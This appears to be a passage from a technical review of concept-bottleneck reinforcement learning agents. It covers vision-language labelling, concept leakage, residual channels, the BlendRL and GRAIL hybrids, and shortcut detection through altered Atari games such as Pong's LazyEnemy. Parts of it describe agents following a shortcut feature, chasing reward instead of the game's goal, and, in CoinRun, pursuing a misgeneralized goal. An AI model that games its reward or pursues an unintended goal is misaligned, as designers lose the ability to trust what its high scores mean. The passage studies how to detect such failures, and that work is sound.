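Swapping predictions between frames with the same true concept values could show whether the prediction errors carry hidden information. If the ball is at height 80 in two frames and the agent predicts 81 in one and 84 in the other, exchanging those predictions should make no difference to a policy that uses only the ball's height. If many such swaps lowered the return, the policy would be using information in the errors that the concept's name doesn't cover.

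### Can a vision-language model supply the labels?

Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the states, using the same number of labels as before. They gave it one or more frames and detailed instructions, such as how to number the squares of a grid. The resulting agents earned 88 per cent of the reference return in DynamicObstacles and 83 per cent in DoorKey, but only 22 per cent in Boxing, 13 per cent in Pong and 6 per cent in CartPole.

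GPT-4o was particularly inaccurate at estimating motion. In CartPole, its mean squared error was 0.01 for both the cart's position and the pole's angle, but 0.31 for the cart's velocity and 0.63 for the pole's angular velocity. The units differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Difficulty predicting velocity also limited Raman and colleagues' neural network predictors to 85 per cent accuracy in CartPole.

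Some of GPT-4o's other mistakes are more surprising. In 38 per cent of cases, it was wrong about whether the door in DoorKey was open, while random guessing would be wrong about half the time. In Boxing, its estimates of the fighters' coordinates were off by more than 5 pixels in 67 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the coordinate.

Extra labels didn't always help. In Boxing, the return fell from 34 to 22 per cent as the number of GPT-4o labels rose from 1,000 to 3,000. If a labeller keeps making the same mistake, the agent may learn that mistake more thoroughly from more labels.

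These results are now mainly of historical interest, since vision-language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o. Researchers have also changed the tasks they give the models. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two common ways to label images. One is to score how similar the model's internal representations of the image and a phrase such as "open door" are. The other is to ask the model whether the concept is present.

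In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use direct questions to train real robots. They argue that similarity scores are unreliable for judging an object's state or its relation to another object, because an image of a cup next to a machine can still resemble the phrase "cup inside the machine".

A language model first proposes concepts for the task. GPT-5.1 then answers yes or no for each concept in each training image. A small model learns to predict these answers, and a decision tree uses its predictions to choose the robot's next skill, such as picking something up. After training, the robot no longer needs GPT-5.1.

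Wen and colleagues tested ConceptTree on four tasks: putting away fruit and snacks, heating bread, serving cola and brewing coffee. It had the highest completion rates overall, and its advantage was clearest on the harder tasks. Three of the four comparison methods also used concepts. The fourth, a vision-language model, chose skills directly from the image and a task description.

The result suggests that automatic yes-or-no labels can be good enough for a real robot. It is weaker evidence of how much performance is lost to the bottleneck, because ConceptTree learned from an expert's choices and the comparison did not include an ordinary image network trained on the same examples. It also does not test reinforcement learning, since the tree copies the expert instead of learning from reward.

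Labelling coordinates in a fast game is also harder than answering yes-or-no questions about a kitchen. Someone would have to repeat the Boxing and Pong experiments with a newer model to find out whether automatic labelling now works on the tasks where GPT-4o failed.

### Do learned concepts mean what their names say?

A concept predictor can learn from the correct labels and still drift away from their meaning if it is also trained to improve the agent's decisions. ConceptTree's predictor has two goals, and the weight λ sets the balance between them:

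L = L_concept + λL_skill

L_concept measures how well the predictions match GPT-5.1's answers. L_skill measures how well a simple classifier can work out the expert's choice from those predictions. Increasing λ may make the predictions more useful for choosing a skill, but it also encourages leakage.

The tree could use the leaked information because it receives numbers between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no answers. Wen and colleagues show that correcting individual concepts can repair wrong decisions, which suggests that those concepts kept much of their meaning.

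Training with rewards can make concepts either more or less accurate, as it did with INSIGHT's object positions in Pong and Breakout.

*GRAIL* (2026) checks spatial concepts more directly. In Skiing, it maps the agent's confidence in "left of the flag" as the player moves around the screen. If the learned concept matches its name, confidence should be high on one side of the flag and low on the other. Such a map can reveal that a concept has drifted from its intended meaning, even when the agent's return is high.

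In *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model picks out the objects that matter for a task. The agent learns to reproduce these concepts as an auxiliary task, so it does not rely on imperfect concepts when choosing actions. It also receives an extra reward based on how accurately it reproduces them, which encourages it to explore the relevant objects.

The agent learned efficiently in five simulated robot tasks, even when the concepts contained errors, and succeeded 80 per cent of the time on a real robot arm. But its policy can use any information in the image, so the concepts it reproduces may not explain its actions.

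## Does letting other information past the concepts recover the return?

An extra channel that bypasses the concepts can recover some of the return when the list of concepts leaves out something the agent needs. In the clearest test so far, adding such a channel raised the win rate of a simulated robot team from 23 to 51 per cent. Adding the missing concepts instead raised it to 83 per cent.

### Games with little to recover

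Some strict bottlenecks, which have no extra channel, perform well enough that there is little return to recover. *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reports that its concept policies match standard ones in three games, which Grupen's thesis describes. In one, agents fetch tomatoes, cook soup and deliver it. In another, Clean Up, they harvest fruit that grows only if somebody cleans a nearby river. The third is capture the flag.

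The match depended on keeping λ, the weight on concept errors, low enough, and the main cooking experiments used 0.1. The simulator supplied the concepts, which included the agents' positions and the state of objects. These concepts leave out little that a player needs, which probably explains why there was no measurable loss in return.

The slight leakage that Grupen detected may also have given these policies a small extra channel by accident.

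Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that their method, CMQ, outperforms ordinary methods. Each CMQ agent has its own network, which estimates the value of its actions from what it has observed. During training, a central network combines these estimates into a single value for the team, which helps to work out how much each agent contributed. The concepts sit in the central network. Each has a probability p of being active and two ways of combining the agents' estimates:

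Q_concept = p·Q⁺ + (1 − p)·Q⁻

The team's value is a weighted sum of these results, plus a term that depends on the overall state of the game.

Ge and colleagues tested CMQ on a foraging game and on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. CMQ did about as well as existing methods on the easy maps. It improved the average win rate by nearly 20 per cent on the hardest ones, although it was not the best on every map.

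The result is weak evidence of how much a bottleneck reduces return, because the agents use the central network only during training. Once trained, each agent acts on its own estimates, which can draw on anything it observes. CMQ also learns its concepts without labels, so people have to interpret them afterwards.

### How a residual works

A residual is a deliberate extra channel. Zabounidis and colleagues add one to a concept policy by giving the action part, f, a second list of numbers:

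π(s) = f(g(s), h(s))

Here g(s) contains the named concepts, as before, and h(s) is the residual, whose numbers have no names. Zabounidis and colleagues call a policy with a residual a "soft" model and one without it a "hard" model.

In principle, a soft model can do at least as well as a hard one with the same concepts, since f can ignore the residual. It can do better if the residual distinguishes situations that have the same concept values.

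The danger is that the network will copy the concepts into the residual and use the copy, so that the named values no longer drive the action. To discourage this, Zabounidis and colleagues apply "whitening" to the two lists together. If x is the combined list for one situation, whitening replaces it with

x′ = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (x − μ)

where μ is the average list over a batch of situations, and D and Λ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. The calculation first subtracts the average. It then rotates the list into directions that are uncorrelated, rescales each direction to the same variance and rotates the result back. Afterwards, no number in the list correlates with any other. If a residual number used to rise whenever the predicted distance to an opponent rose, it no longer does.

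In practice the separation is incomplete. Zabounidis and colleagues approximate it by repeating a correction step, and they stop after two repetitions because more tended to make training unstable.

Even perfect whitening removes only linear relationships. Suppose a concept gives an opponent's sideways offset, which is equally likely to be left or right. The square of the offset is uncorrelated with the offset, but it determines how far to the side the opponent is. A residual could carry that square through whitening unchanged.

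### The game of tag

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the models in a game between two equal teams of robots. The attackers try to reach a goal and the defenders try to stop them. A robot can tag an opponent that is close by and in front of it, which removes that opponent from play. The defenders win if they tag every attacker or time runs out.

Only the defenders learn. The attackers sweep up the left side, sweep up the right side or move at random. The defenders observe the positions, velocities and orientations of all the robots, and which ones are out of the game, so they don't have to interpret images. An expert chose five concepts:

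- range: whether an opponent is close enough to tag
- strategy: which of the three plans the attackers are following
- target: which opponent to pursue
- orientation: the angle to each opponent
- position: the distance to each opponent

The hard model used all five. The soft model used only range, strategy and target, along with a residual. In the two-against-two game, it had 9 numbers for the concepts and 23 for the residual. The baseline had 128 unnamed numbers and no concepts. These are the percentages of simulated games that the defenders won:

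| Robots per team | Hard model | Soft model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83 | 51 | 19 |
| 3 | 74 | 55 | 16 |
| 5 | 78 | 32 | 31 |

At first sight, the residual seems to do harm. But the hard and soft models also differ in their concepts, so the table cannot separate the effect of the residual from that of the two missing concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues also trained hard models on shorter lists, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

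| Concepts | Residual? | Wins, 2 per team | Wins, 3 per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, strategy, target | No | 23 | 27 |
| Range, strategy, target | Yes | 51 | 55 |
| Orientation, position | No | 80 | 72 |
| All five | No | 83 | 74 |

With the same three concepts, the residual added 28 percentage points in each game. Including orientation and position in the concept list added 60 points in one game and 47 in the other. Those two concepts were almost enough on their own. The results don't include all five concepts with a residual, which would show whether the residual still helps when the list is already good.

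The soft model could have matched the hard one, but it didn't reliably learn to pass on the two angles and two distances. It observed where every robot was and which way it faced, and 23 numbers are more than enough to encode those four values.

The soft model's win rate in the two-against-two game had a spread of 35 percentage points. Each average covers only two training runs, so the win rate was roughly 80 per cent in one run and roughly 20 per cent in the other. In the five-against-five game, the soft model did no better than the baseline. The network learns what to compute for a concept directly from its label, but it has to learn what to compute in the residual from the reward.

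The baseline had the same problem more severely. It learned to drive in circles while constantly trying to tag, whatever its opponents did. On real robots, this routine won 7 games out of 20, compared with 5 for the hard model and 2 for the soft one. Twenty games are too few to rank the three, but the concept models clearly lost most of their advantage. Both misclassified the attackers' strategy about half the time on real robots, compared with less than a tenth of the time in simulation.

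Zabounidis and colleagues trained the tag models with a weight λ of 10 on concept errors. That weight was high enough to eliminate the reward in most of Grupen's games, so a value of λ that is safe in one task may be disastrous in another.

### Blending rules with a neural network

Instead of adding unnamed numbers to the concepts, a hybrid policy can combine the decisions of two separate policies. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, pair a logic policy, which applies rules to named objects and relations, with a neural policy that sees the pixels:

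π(s) = β·π_neural(s) + (1 − β)·π_logic(s)

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and changes from moment to moment. In Kangaroo, the logic policy has rules such as "go up if the player is on a ladder" and "go right if the player is to the left of a ladder on the same floor". A second set of rules determines β, giving more weight to the neural policy when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close, and to the logic policy when nothing is nearby. Training adjusts how much each rule counts.

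Suppose a monkey is close and β is 0.9. If the neural policy gives punching a probability of 0.8 and the logic policy gives it 0, the agent punches with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Once the monkey has gone and β has dropped to 0.1, the same two policies would give punching a probability of only 0.08. (These numbers are invented.)

GPT-4o wrote the rules and the functions that evaluate relations such as "close by". Shindo and colleagues deliberately left some facts out of the model's instructions, including that the player can punch monkeys in Kangaroo and shoot enemies in Seaquest. The neural policy had to make up for these gaps, so the experiment directly tests whether an extra channel can compensate for incomplete concepts.

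These are the human-normalised scores. BlendRL's authors did not test Skiing.

| Game | PPO from pixels | DQN from pixels | NUDGE (rules only) | SCoBots | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 26 | 98 | 112 | 150 | 474 |
| Seaquest | 15 | 61 | −4 | 52 | 95 |
| Donkey Kong | 28 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 48 |

BlendRL beats the readable agents by a wide margin, most obviously in Seaquest, where NUDGE does worse than random play. NUDGE also uses different rules, so the margin doesn't measure exactly what the neural policy adds. A cleaner test would run BlendRL's own rules in the full games with the neural policy switched off.

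The comparison with pixel agents is much less impressive than it looks, because the table uses a lower human reference score than the one used for SCoBots earlier. For Seaquest, the table lists the guided SCoBot's 2,411 points as 52 and INSIGHT's 2,666 as 58, which implies a human reference of about 4,400 points. Delfosse and colleagues used 20,182. BlendRL's 95 therefore corresponds to about 4,200 points, a fifth of the way from random play to the higher reference.

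The same kind of conversion gives BlendRL 12,600 to 12,800 points in Kangaroo, about three times the guided SCoBot's score but slightly less than the 13,297 and 13,525 that ordinary PPO agents have reached from pixels. The PPO agent in BlendRL's table converts to only 700 to 800 points, about as low as the weak pixel baseline in the SCoBots comparison.

In Kangaroo, BlendRL closes most of the gap between SCoBots and a well-trained pixel agent. In Seaquest, it scores more than twice what PPO did after 200 million frames, but about 3 per cent of C51's score.

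The logic policy seems to contribute to BlendRL's behaviour. Shindo and colleagues removed the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest and the barrels from Donkey Kong, then tested agents trained on the normal games. The PPO agent scored zero in all three. BlendRL averaged 187, 113 and 263 points, with spreads of more than 100, so it could still make some progress without the enemies or barrels.

### Learning what "left of" means

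BlendRL needs a ready-made definition of every relation, and a sensible definition in one game can be wrong in another. In Kangaroo, being "left of a ladder" is useful only if the player is on the same floor. In Seaquest, a diver can be to the left at any depth. *GRAIL* extends BlendRL by learning these definitions:

1. A language model writes a short program for each relation. The program takes the horizontal and vertical offset between two objects and returns a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true).
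2. A small neural network takes the same offset and learns its own version of the relation.
3. Training rewards the network for helping the agent to earn points, and penalises it for disagreeing with the language model's program. The program and the network are compared at 2,401 offsets, arranged in a 49 × 49 grid.
4. The penalty can fade during training, so that experience in the game has the final say.

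The agent first learns its relations in simplified games without enemies, using only the logic policy. It then learns the neural policy and the blending weights in the full game, while the relations stay fixed.

The first stage is a test of acting through named relations alone. These are the returns with definitions from Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 language model:

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
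|---|---|---|---|
| PPO from pixels | 1,045 | 453 | −5,492 |
| Logic policy, Claude's definitions unchanged | 910 | 559 | −5,388 |
| Logic policy, GRAIL's learned definitions | 3,625 | 981 | −5,021 |
| Logic policy, expert's definitions | 3,683 | 983 | not tested |

GRAIL almost matched the expert in both games where a comparison was possible. It did much worse when it used the language model's definitions unchanged, so getting a relation slightly wrong can hurt performance a lot. In Skiing, the learned version of "left of the flag" covers the area uphill of the flag, because a skier has to start steering before reaching it.

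The gaps between the Skiing scores are all far smaller than the PPO agent's spread of 2,496. GRAIL's blending rule for Skiing always selects the logic policy, so no extra channel contributes to its score there. GRAIL's score is better than the guided SCoBot's −6,530 but worse than the −3,204 of the pixel agent trained with extra rewards, though the training conditions differed.

### When more reward means fewer goals

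For the full games, *GRAIL* reports each agent's return and how often it achieved the game's main goal. In Kangaroo the goal is to reach the young kangaroo at the top, and in Seaquest it is to rescue six divers and surface.

| Agent | Kangaroo return | Kangaroo goals per game | Seaquest return | Seaquest goals per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO from pixels | 2,589 | 0.65 | 2,216 | 0.00 |
| BlendRL, expert's definitions | 5,925 | 3.48 | 4,706 | 0.00 |
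| GRAIL, GPT-4o's suggestions | 4,993 | 0.66 | 334 | 1.05 |
| GRAIL, Claude's suggestions | 8,155 | 0.79 | 868 | 0.87 |

The agent with the highest return in Kangaroo reached the young kangaroo less than a quarter as often as BlendRL did. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest return but never completed a rescue. GRAIL with GPT-4o's suggestions completed about one rescue per game, but its return was only 7 per cent of BlendRL's.

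During training, the agents received 20 points for finishing a level and 1 point for any other reward, so twenty other rewards were worth as much as finishing. An agent that is good at fighting can collect these without progressing through the level. Because the neural policy handles the fighting, it may draw the agent away from finishing the level even as it recovers return.

The experiment doesn't establish that the neural policy is the cause. GRAIL's logic policies reached the young kangaroo twice per game in the first stage, but they faced no enemies there and earned rewards only for the main goal. BlendRL, which also has a neural policy, reached the goal more often than any other agent in the full version of Kangaroo. Still, a higher return after adding a channel doesn't necessarily mean the agent got better at what its designers wanted.

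BlendRL's 5,925 points in Kangaroo are also less than half its score in the original paper. The set-ups differ, but a gap that large between two versions of the same agent is a reason not to conclude much from smaller differences between agents.

### Using concepts only as a training signal

CDE, a robot-learning method from Mao and colleagues, has no bottleneck, because its agent learns to reproduce the concepts but can act on anything in the image. The concepts are masks that mark the pixels belonging to an object, such as a microwave's door handle. The agent earns extra reward when it reproduces the masks poorly, so it seeks out views of the object that it hasn't yet learned.

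Mao and colleagues compared CDE with an agent whose policy received the masks as an additional input. They corrupted the masks to different degrees and measured how often each agent completed its task. CDE succeeded at least 70 per cent of the time in all five simulated tasks, even when the masks were only 25 per cent accurate. The other agent's success rate fell to as low as 30 per cent. CDE can work around errors in the masks because its policy learns from them but does not act on them directly.

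The extra reward accounts for much of the benefit. Without it, the average success rate dropped from 88 to 44 per cent. A simpler reward, based on how many of the object's pixels were visible, brought it back to 84 per cent, so much of the gain comes from keeping the right object in view.

But CDE's success is no evidence that it has learned its concepts. It outperformed the alternatives on a knob-turning task even though the masks from its teacher, a vision-language model, barely overlapped the correct ones. The area they shared was less than 1 per cent of the area they covered together. The policy therefore can't have used accurate masks from its teacher to find the knob.

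### What can still be traced to the concepts?

A strict concept policy treats situations with the same concept values alike. If there is no leakage, someone who knows those values and understands f therefore has the whole explanation for the policy's choice.

A residual removes that guarantee. The soft tag model might predict "attackers on the left, opponent in range" in two situations but tag in only one, because its 23 unnamed numbers differ. Zabounidis and colleagues suspect that a larger residual makes a policy harder to interpret, but they did not measure this. On the real robots, correcting the concepts greatly improved the hard model's results but did not improve the soft model's.

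One way to measure the loss of interpretability would be to keep the concepts fixed, swap in residuals from other situations and count how often the action changes. If the action rarely changed, the concepts would still explain most of the behaviour.

BlendRL keeps more of the guarantee, because its two policies meet only at the end. Rearranging its formula gives

π(s) − π_logic(s) = β·(π_neural(s) − π_logic(s))

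so the neural policy can't change the probability of any action by more than β. When β is 0.1, the rules determine every probability to within 10 percentage points. A residual has no such limit, since f can combine named and unnamed numbers however it likes.

Even a small β can change which action the agent takes if it always plays its most probable action and the rules rate two actions almost equally. BlendRL's training also adds a bonus for keeping β away from 0 and 1. The bonus stops either policy from taking over completely, but it favours decisions that depend partly on both.

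The logic half has its own weaknesses when the agent learns what its relations mean. GRAIL's agents achieved more goals as their relations moved away from the language model's definitions, but some relations moved so far that readable rules containing them are easy to misunderstand. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" sometimes became true because of a different ladder on another floor, and "on the ladder" favoured the top floor wherever the ladder was, possibly because reaching the top earns a large reward.

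In tag, adding two concepts to name the missing information increased wins more than the residual did and kept the policy readable. Naming the missing information is harder for skills such as timing a punch or dodging a coconut, which people can perform without being able to say exactly what they are reacting to.

BlendRL lets the neural policy take over when enemies are near. Its rules can explain why the kangaroo is walking towards a ladder, but when the neural policy throws a punch, the user gets only a map of the pixels that influenced it, with no rule explaining why they led to the punch.

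## Do concept bottlenecks expose shortcuts that would otherwise be missed?

In Pong, a concept bottleneck helped researchers find that an agent was positioning its paddle by the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The opponent's paddle was a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts good actions in training but isn't what the task is about. Many pixel agents used the same shortcut, which researchers could not tell from their high scores. But the bottleneck did not stop the agent from learning the shortcut, and researchers still had to alter the game to check what the agent was doing.

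### Following the wrong paddle

Delfosse and colleagues noticed the problem while reading the decision tree of an unguided SCoBot. In the game state they show, the agent chooses its move based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignores the ball.

This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. To measure how closely the paddle follows the ball, Delfosse and colleagues had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of both every 10 frames. The Pearson correlation was 99.6 per cent. Two rank correlations, which compare only the order of the heights, were 99.5 per cent (Spearman) and 96.4 per cent (Kendall).

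A rough calculation shows how useful the opponent's paddle is as a guide. The ball's height varies over a range of 156 pixels. If it is spread evenly over that range, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels, and the typical error in predicting it from the opponent's paddle is

45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels

The agent's own paddle is 16 pixels high, so an error of 4 pixels rarely matters. The correlation may be weaker against a good agent, since the opponent must fall behind the ball whenever it misses. It is evidently still strong enough for the agent to win, as the unguided SCoBots averaged 17.2 points in ordinary Pong, slightly more than the pixel agents trained alongside them.

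Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents prefer the paddle to the ball because the ball flickers on the screen, making the paddle a more reliable signal. That could well explain the preference in pixel agents, but it is less convincing for SCoBots, which read positions from the game's memory and so aren't affected by flicker.

### Why importance maps gave no warning

Researchers usually inspect a pixel agent by drawing an importance map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affect the agent's output. Delfosse and colleagues did this for Pong agents trained with PPO and DQN. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks reassuring because a good player should watch all three.

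A map shows where the important pixels are but not how the agent uses them. A sensible agent might use the ball to position its paddle and the opponent's paddle to decide where to aim, while an agent relying on the shortcut might use the opponent's paddle to position its own and the ball only for timing. Both could produce much the same map. The decision tree was more informative because it showed the relation being tested, the distance between the paddles, and the move that followed from it.

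In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how people used saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They proposed treating each explanation as a hypothesis and testing it by changing the game. For example, if a map seems to show that an agent is tracking an object, researchers can move the object and see whether the agent responds. They tested three kinds of saliency map on Atari agents and concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behavior than for explaining it.

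### Hiding the opponent and stopping it

Delfosse and colleagues tested the Pong hypothesis with two altered versions of the game. In NoEnemy, the opponent plays normally but is invisible. In LazyEnemy, the opponent is visible but stays still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back.

Both the pixel agents and the unguided SCoBots dropped to about the level of random play when the opponent was hidden. Several DQN agents failed similarly.

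That result shows that the agents needed to see the opponent, but not why. None of them had played without a visible opponent, and a neural network can behave erratically when its input is unfamiliar. The performance of an agent that positioned its paddle by the ball and used the opponent only for aiming might also have collapsed. The problem may be worse for an agent that receives a list of objects, because the program has to enter some value for the missing one. If it enters zeros, the agent may act as though the opponent were in a corner of the screen.

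LazyEnemy is a better test because nothing disappears and the opponent's paddle is somewhere it could be in a normal game. Only the paddle's relationship to the ball changes. The paddle stops just when the agent needs to know where the ball is going, which should send an agent that follows the opponent to the wrong place without affecting one that follows the ball.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes how the altered game works. Pong stores the opponent's height in two bytes of memory. Changing one has no effect, because the game overwrites it at the next step, but changing the other moves the paddle. While the ball travels towards the agent, the program keeps resetting that second byte to the height at which the opponent last touched the ball.

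Pixel agents trained with PPO for 10 million frames averaged 16.0 points in ordinary Pong and −12.6 in LazyEnemy, an altered version of the game. Other agents trained in LazyEnemy from the start averaged 18.1, so the altered game is no harder to learn.

The drop is large, but −12.6 is still well above the −20.1 scored by random play and close to the average of −12.2 for the people who tried LazyEnemy. The agents may have made some use of the ball. They may also have been lucky with flat shots, because a ball that travels straight across the court arrives at the height where the opponent hit it.

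In their 2025 study of altered games, Blüml and colleagues tested agents trained for 200 million frames. In LazyEnemy, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15. Three other algorithms scored between −13 and −18.

The exception was IMPALA, an algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. It scored 9 points in ordinary Pong and 6 in LazyEnemy, a difference that could be due to chance. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its way of collecting data and its smoother updates may help, but they did not test this. They also had to run IMPALA in different software from the other algorithms. Still, the result suggests that the shortcut is common among pixel agents but not inevitable.

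All these Pong tests come from overlapping teams at the Technical University of Darmstadt. This matters less because the altered games are public and other researchers trained most of the pixel agents in the 2025 study. A replication by another group would still be useful, especially for the concept agents.

### Is the tree a faithful copy?

The tree that revealed the shortcut was only VIPER's copy of the neural network that learned to play, so the tree might use the opponent's paddle even if the network mostly used the ball.

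This mistake is unusually easy to make in Pong. The two heights are almost interchangeable in normal play, so a tree that tests either one can reproduce nearly all of the network's moves. The fitting algorithm picks whichever height fits slightly better, which may not be the one the network relies on. Even a tree that agreed with the network in 99 per cent of ordinary game states could give the wrong reason for the network's moves.

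Comparing the tree and the network when the ball and the opponent are at different heights would be more useful. Suppose the agent's paddle is at height 90, the ball at 120 and the stationary opponent at 60, measured from the top of the screen. An agent following the ball should move down, and one following the opponent should move up. Comparing the tree's and the network's actions in a few thousand such states would show whether they use the same information. Delfosse and colleagues don't report this comparison or how often the two agree in ordinary play.

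Indirect evidence suggests that the tree described the network correctly. In their masking study, Blüml and colleagues trained a neural network on a list of object positions and sizes, and tested it without copying it into a tree. It scored 21 in ordinary Pong, the highest possible score, and −21 in LazyEnemy, the lowest. So networks that receive object positions can learn this shortcut, although this network's inputs did not include relations such as distance.

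One path through a tree is also only a small part of the policy, and the agent might use the ball's position in other situations. Counting how often the paths taken in real games test that position would better show how much the agent ignores it.

Reading a policy is harder still when it isn't a tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a survey in which people rate whether they can check that a Pong policy chooses the right action for the right reasons. One policy in the survey is a set of equations that multiplies the paddles' coordinates by coefficients, adds them up and cubes the result. All the inputs have names, but it would take some work to find out which ones the agent depends on.

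### Do objects protect an agent from the shortcut?

The masking study also tested agents that see simplified pictures instead of a list. Some pictures kept the objects but blacked out the background. Others replaced each object with a filled rectangle, or gave each class of object its own picture (the "planes" described earlier). These are the Pong scores:

| What the agent receives | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy | Opponent hidden |
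|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4.4 | not tested |
| Objects on a black background | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Filled rectangles | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Rectangles shaded by class | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The list is the closest of these to a concept bottleneck, and the agent that used it did worst. A list of coordinates doesn't show that the ball matters more than the opponent, but a convolutional network can easily detect the ball when it is next to the paddle. Blüml and colleagues think that this preference for nearby objects, together with the removal of the background, led the agents to follow the ball.

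Their explanation fits the scores, but the evidence for it is limited. Each score comes from three training runs, and the results for the rectangles and planes varied widely, with confidence intervals from just below zero to 20. Some of those agents may have learned the shortcut while others didn't.

The table also shows that four kinds of agent scored a perfect 21 in the NoEnemy test, which hides the opponent. The game therefore remains fully playable, and an unfamiliar picture doesn't necessarily make an agent fail.

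Blüml and colleagues dispute that an agent needs symbolic descriptions to avoid the Pong shortcut, but not that the shortcut exists. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) likewise points out that reasoning about objects doesn't help separate the ball from the opponent's paddle when the two always move together. It proposes learning a causal model of the game. A ball bounces off a paddle the same way whatever the opponent does, so an agent that plans with such a model should still be able to return the ball.

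A list of concepts rules out shortcuts that use information missing from the list. If an agent never receives colours, for example, it can't learn to depend on them. The bottleneck doesn't prevent shortcuts that use listed concepts, such as the opponent's height, but it can make them visible.

### What happens in other altered games?

Pong is one of many games in which small changes cause trouble. By 2025, HackAtari offered 224 variations of 33 games, and Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 of those games. These are some of the scores for two kinds of pixel agent:

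| Game | Change | PPO, before → after | IMPALA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | The agent's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved by 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

About 130 people also played 15 of the games. Each person learned one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version. Average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. The exceptions were Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that chase the player, and Ms. Pac-Man, where it rearranges the maze.

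SCoBots lost the least of the agents tested, about 20 per cent of their human-normalised score overall. Those that acted through decision trees lost less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes had very little effect on agents that worked from object descriptions, but most gameplay changes still greatly reduced their performance.

Object-based pictures can make an agent more fragile. The masking study tested agents on a version of River Raid with a straight river. The pixel agent's score fell from 7,849 to 6,689, while the score of the agent that saw objects on a black background fell from 7,939 to 2,904. The black background hid the riverbanks, so the second agent had probably memorised the river's course.

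*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds et al., 2026) found the same general pattern in a new, much faster version of the Atari games. PPO agents trained on 15 ordinary games usually scored lower on altered versions, even when the change made the game easier or only replaced the objects' images.

A lower score doesn't always mean that an agent used a shortcut. In the *HackAtari* experiments, Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents directly on Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, and those agents scored zero too. People averaged 12,200 points in the same version. Removing the monkeys takes away the easy points for punching them, but the agents could still have scored by collecting fruit or reaching the young kangaroo. The zeros show that the agents hadn't learned another way to score, but don't reveal a misleading feature like the opponent's paddle. Donkey Kong without barrels gave the same result.

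Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge in *JAXtari* that some changes alter the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy, so they recommend reporting changes to appearance, game dynamics and rewards separately. Training a second agent on the altered game, as in the LazyEnemy experiment, is another useful check. If that agent does well, the first agent didn't fail because the task was impossible.

### Lazy teammates and false coordination

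Concept bottlenecks can also help when several agents share a reward and it isn't clear which of them are contributing. Grupen tests this by replacing selected concept values (in the simplest case, with zero) while a team plays and measuring how much the reward falls.

One can test whether agent A coordinates with agent B by replacing everything A's bottleneck contains about B, such as B's position and orientation. If A's choices depend on B, the team's reward should drop. Two agents may look coordinated but fail this test. In capture the flag, for example, they might move together only because both are chasing the same opponent.

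Grupen replaces an agent's concepts about itself to test whether it is lazy, meaning that it adds nothing to the team's reward. Without correct information about its position, an agent should rarely be able to do anything useful. If the team earns just as much as before, the agent was probably contributing little.

This is much easier than the Pong tests because it doesn't require reprogramming the game. One could test the Pong shortcut the same way, by changing only the opponent's height in the agent's list and checking whether the agent's move changes. An ordinary pixel network has no single value to replace.

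Setting a concept to zero may give the policy an unusual value or place a teammate somewhere specific, so reward could fall because the input is misleading rather than because coordination is lost. Conversely, A can keep coordinating after the obvious concepts are zeroed if other concepts reveal where B is or the information leaks through the bottleneck.

An agent can also be useful without responding to anything. In the game of tag described earlier, the baseline robots drove in circles whatever happened and still won some games. A test that replaces concepts would probably classify such robots as lazy.

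### Could behavioural tests have found it alone?

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a similar problem without looking inside the agent. The experimenters used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to play skilfully but for the wrong goal.

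This happened less often when more of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that even agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the test levels. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent could also learn to pursue the coin by continuing to train in the changed levels, without any reward there.

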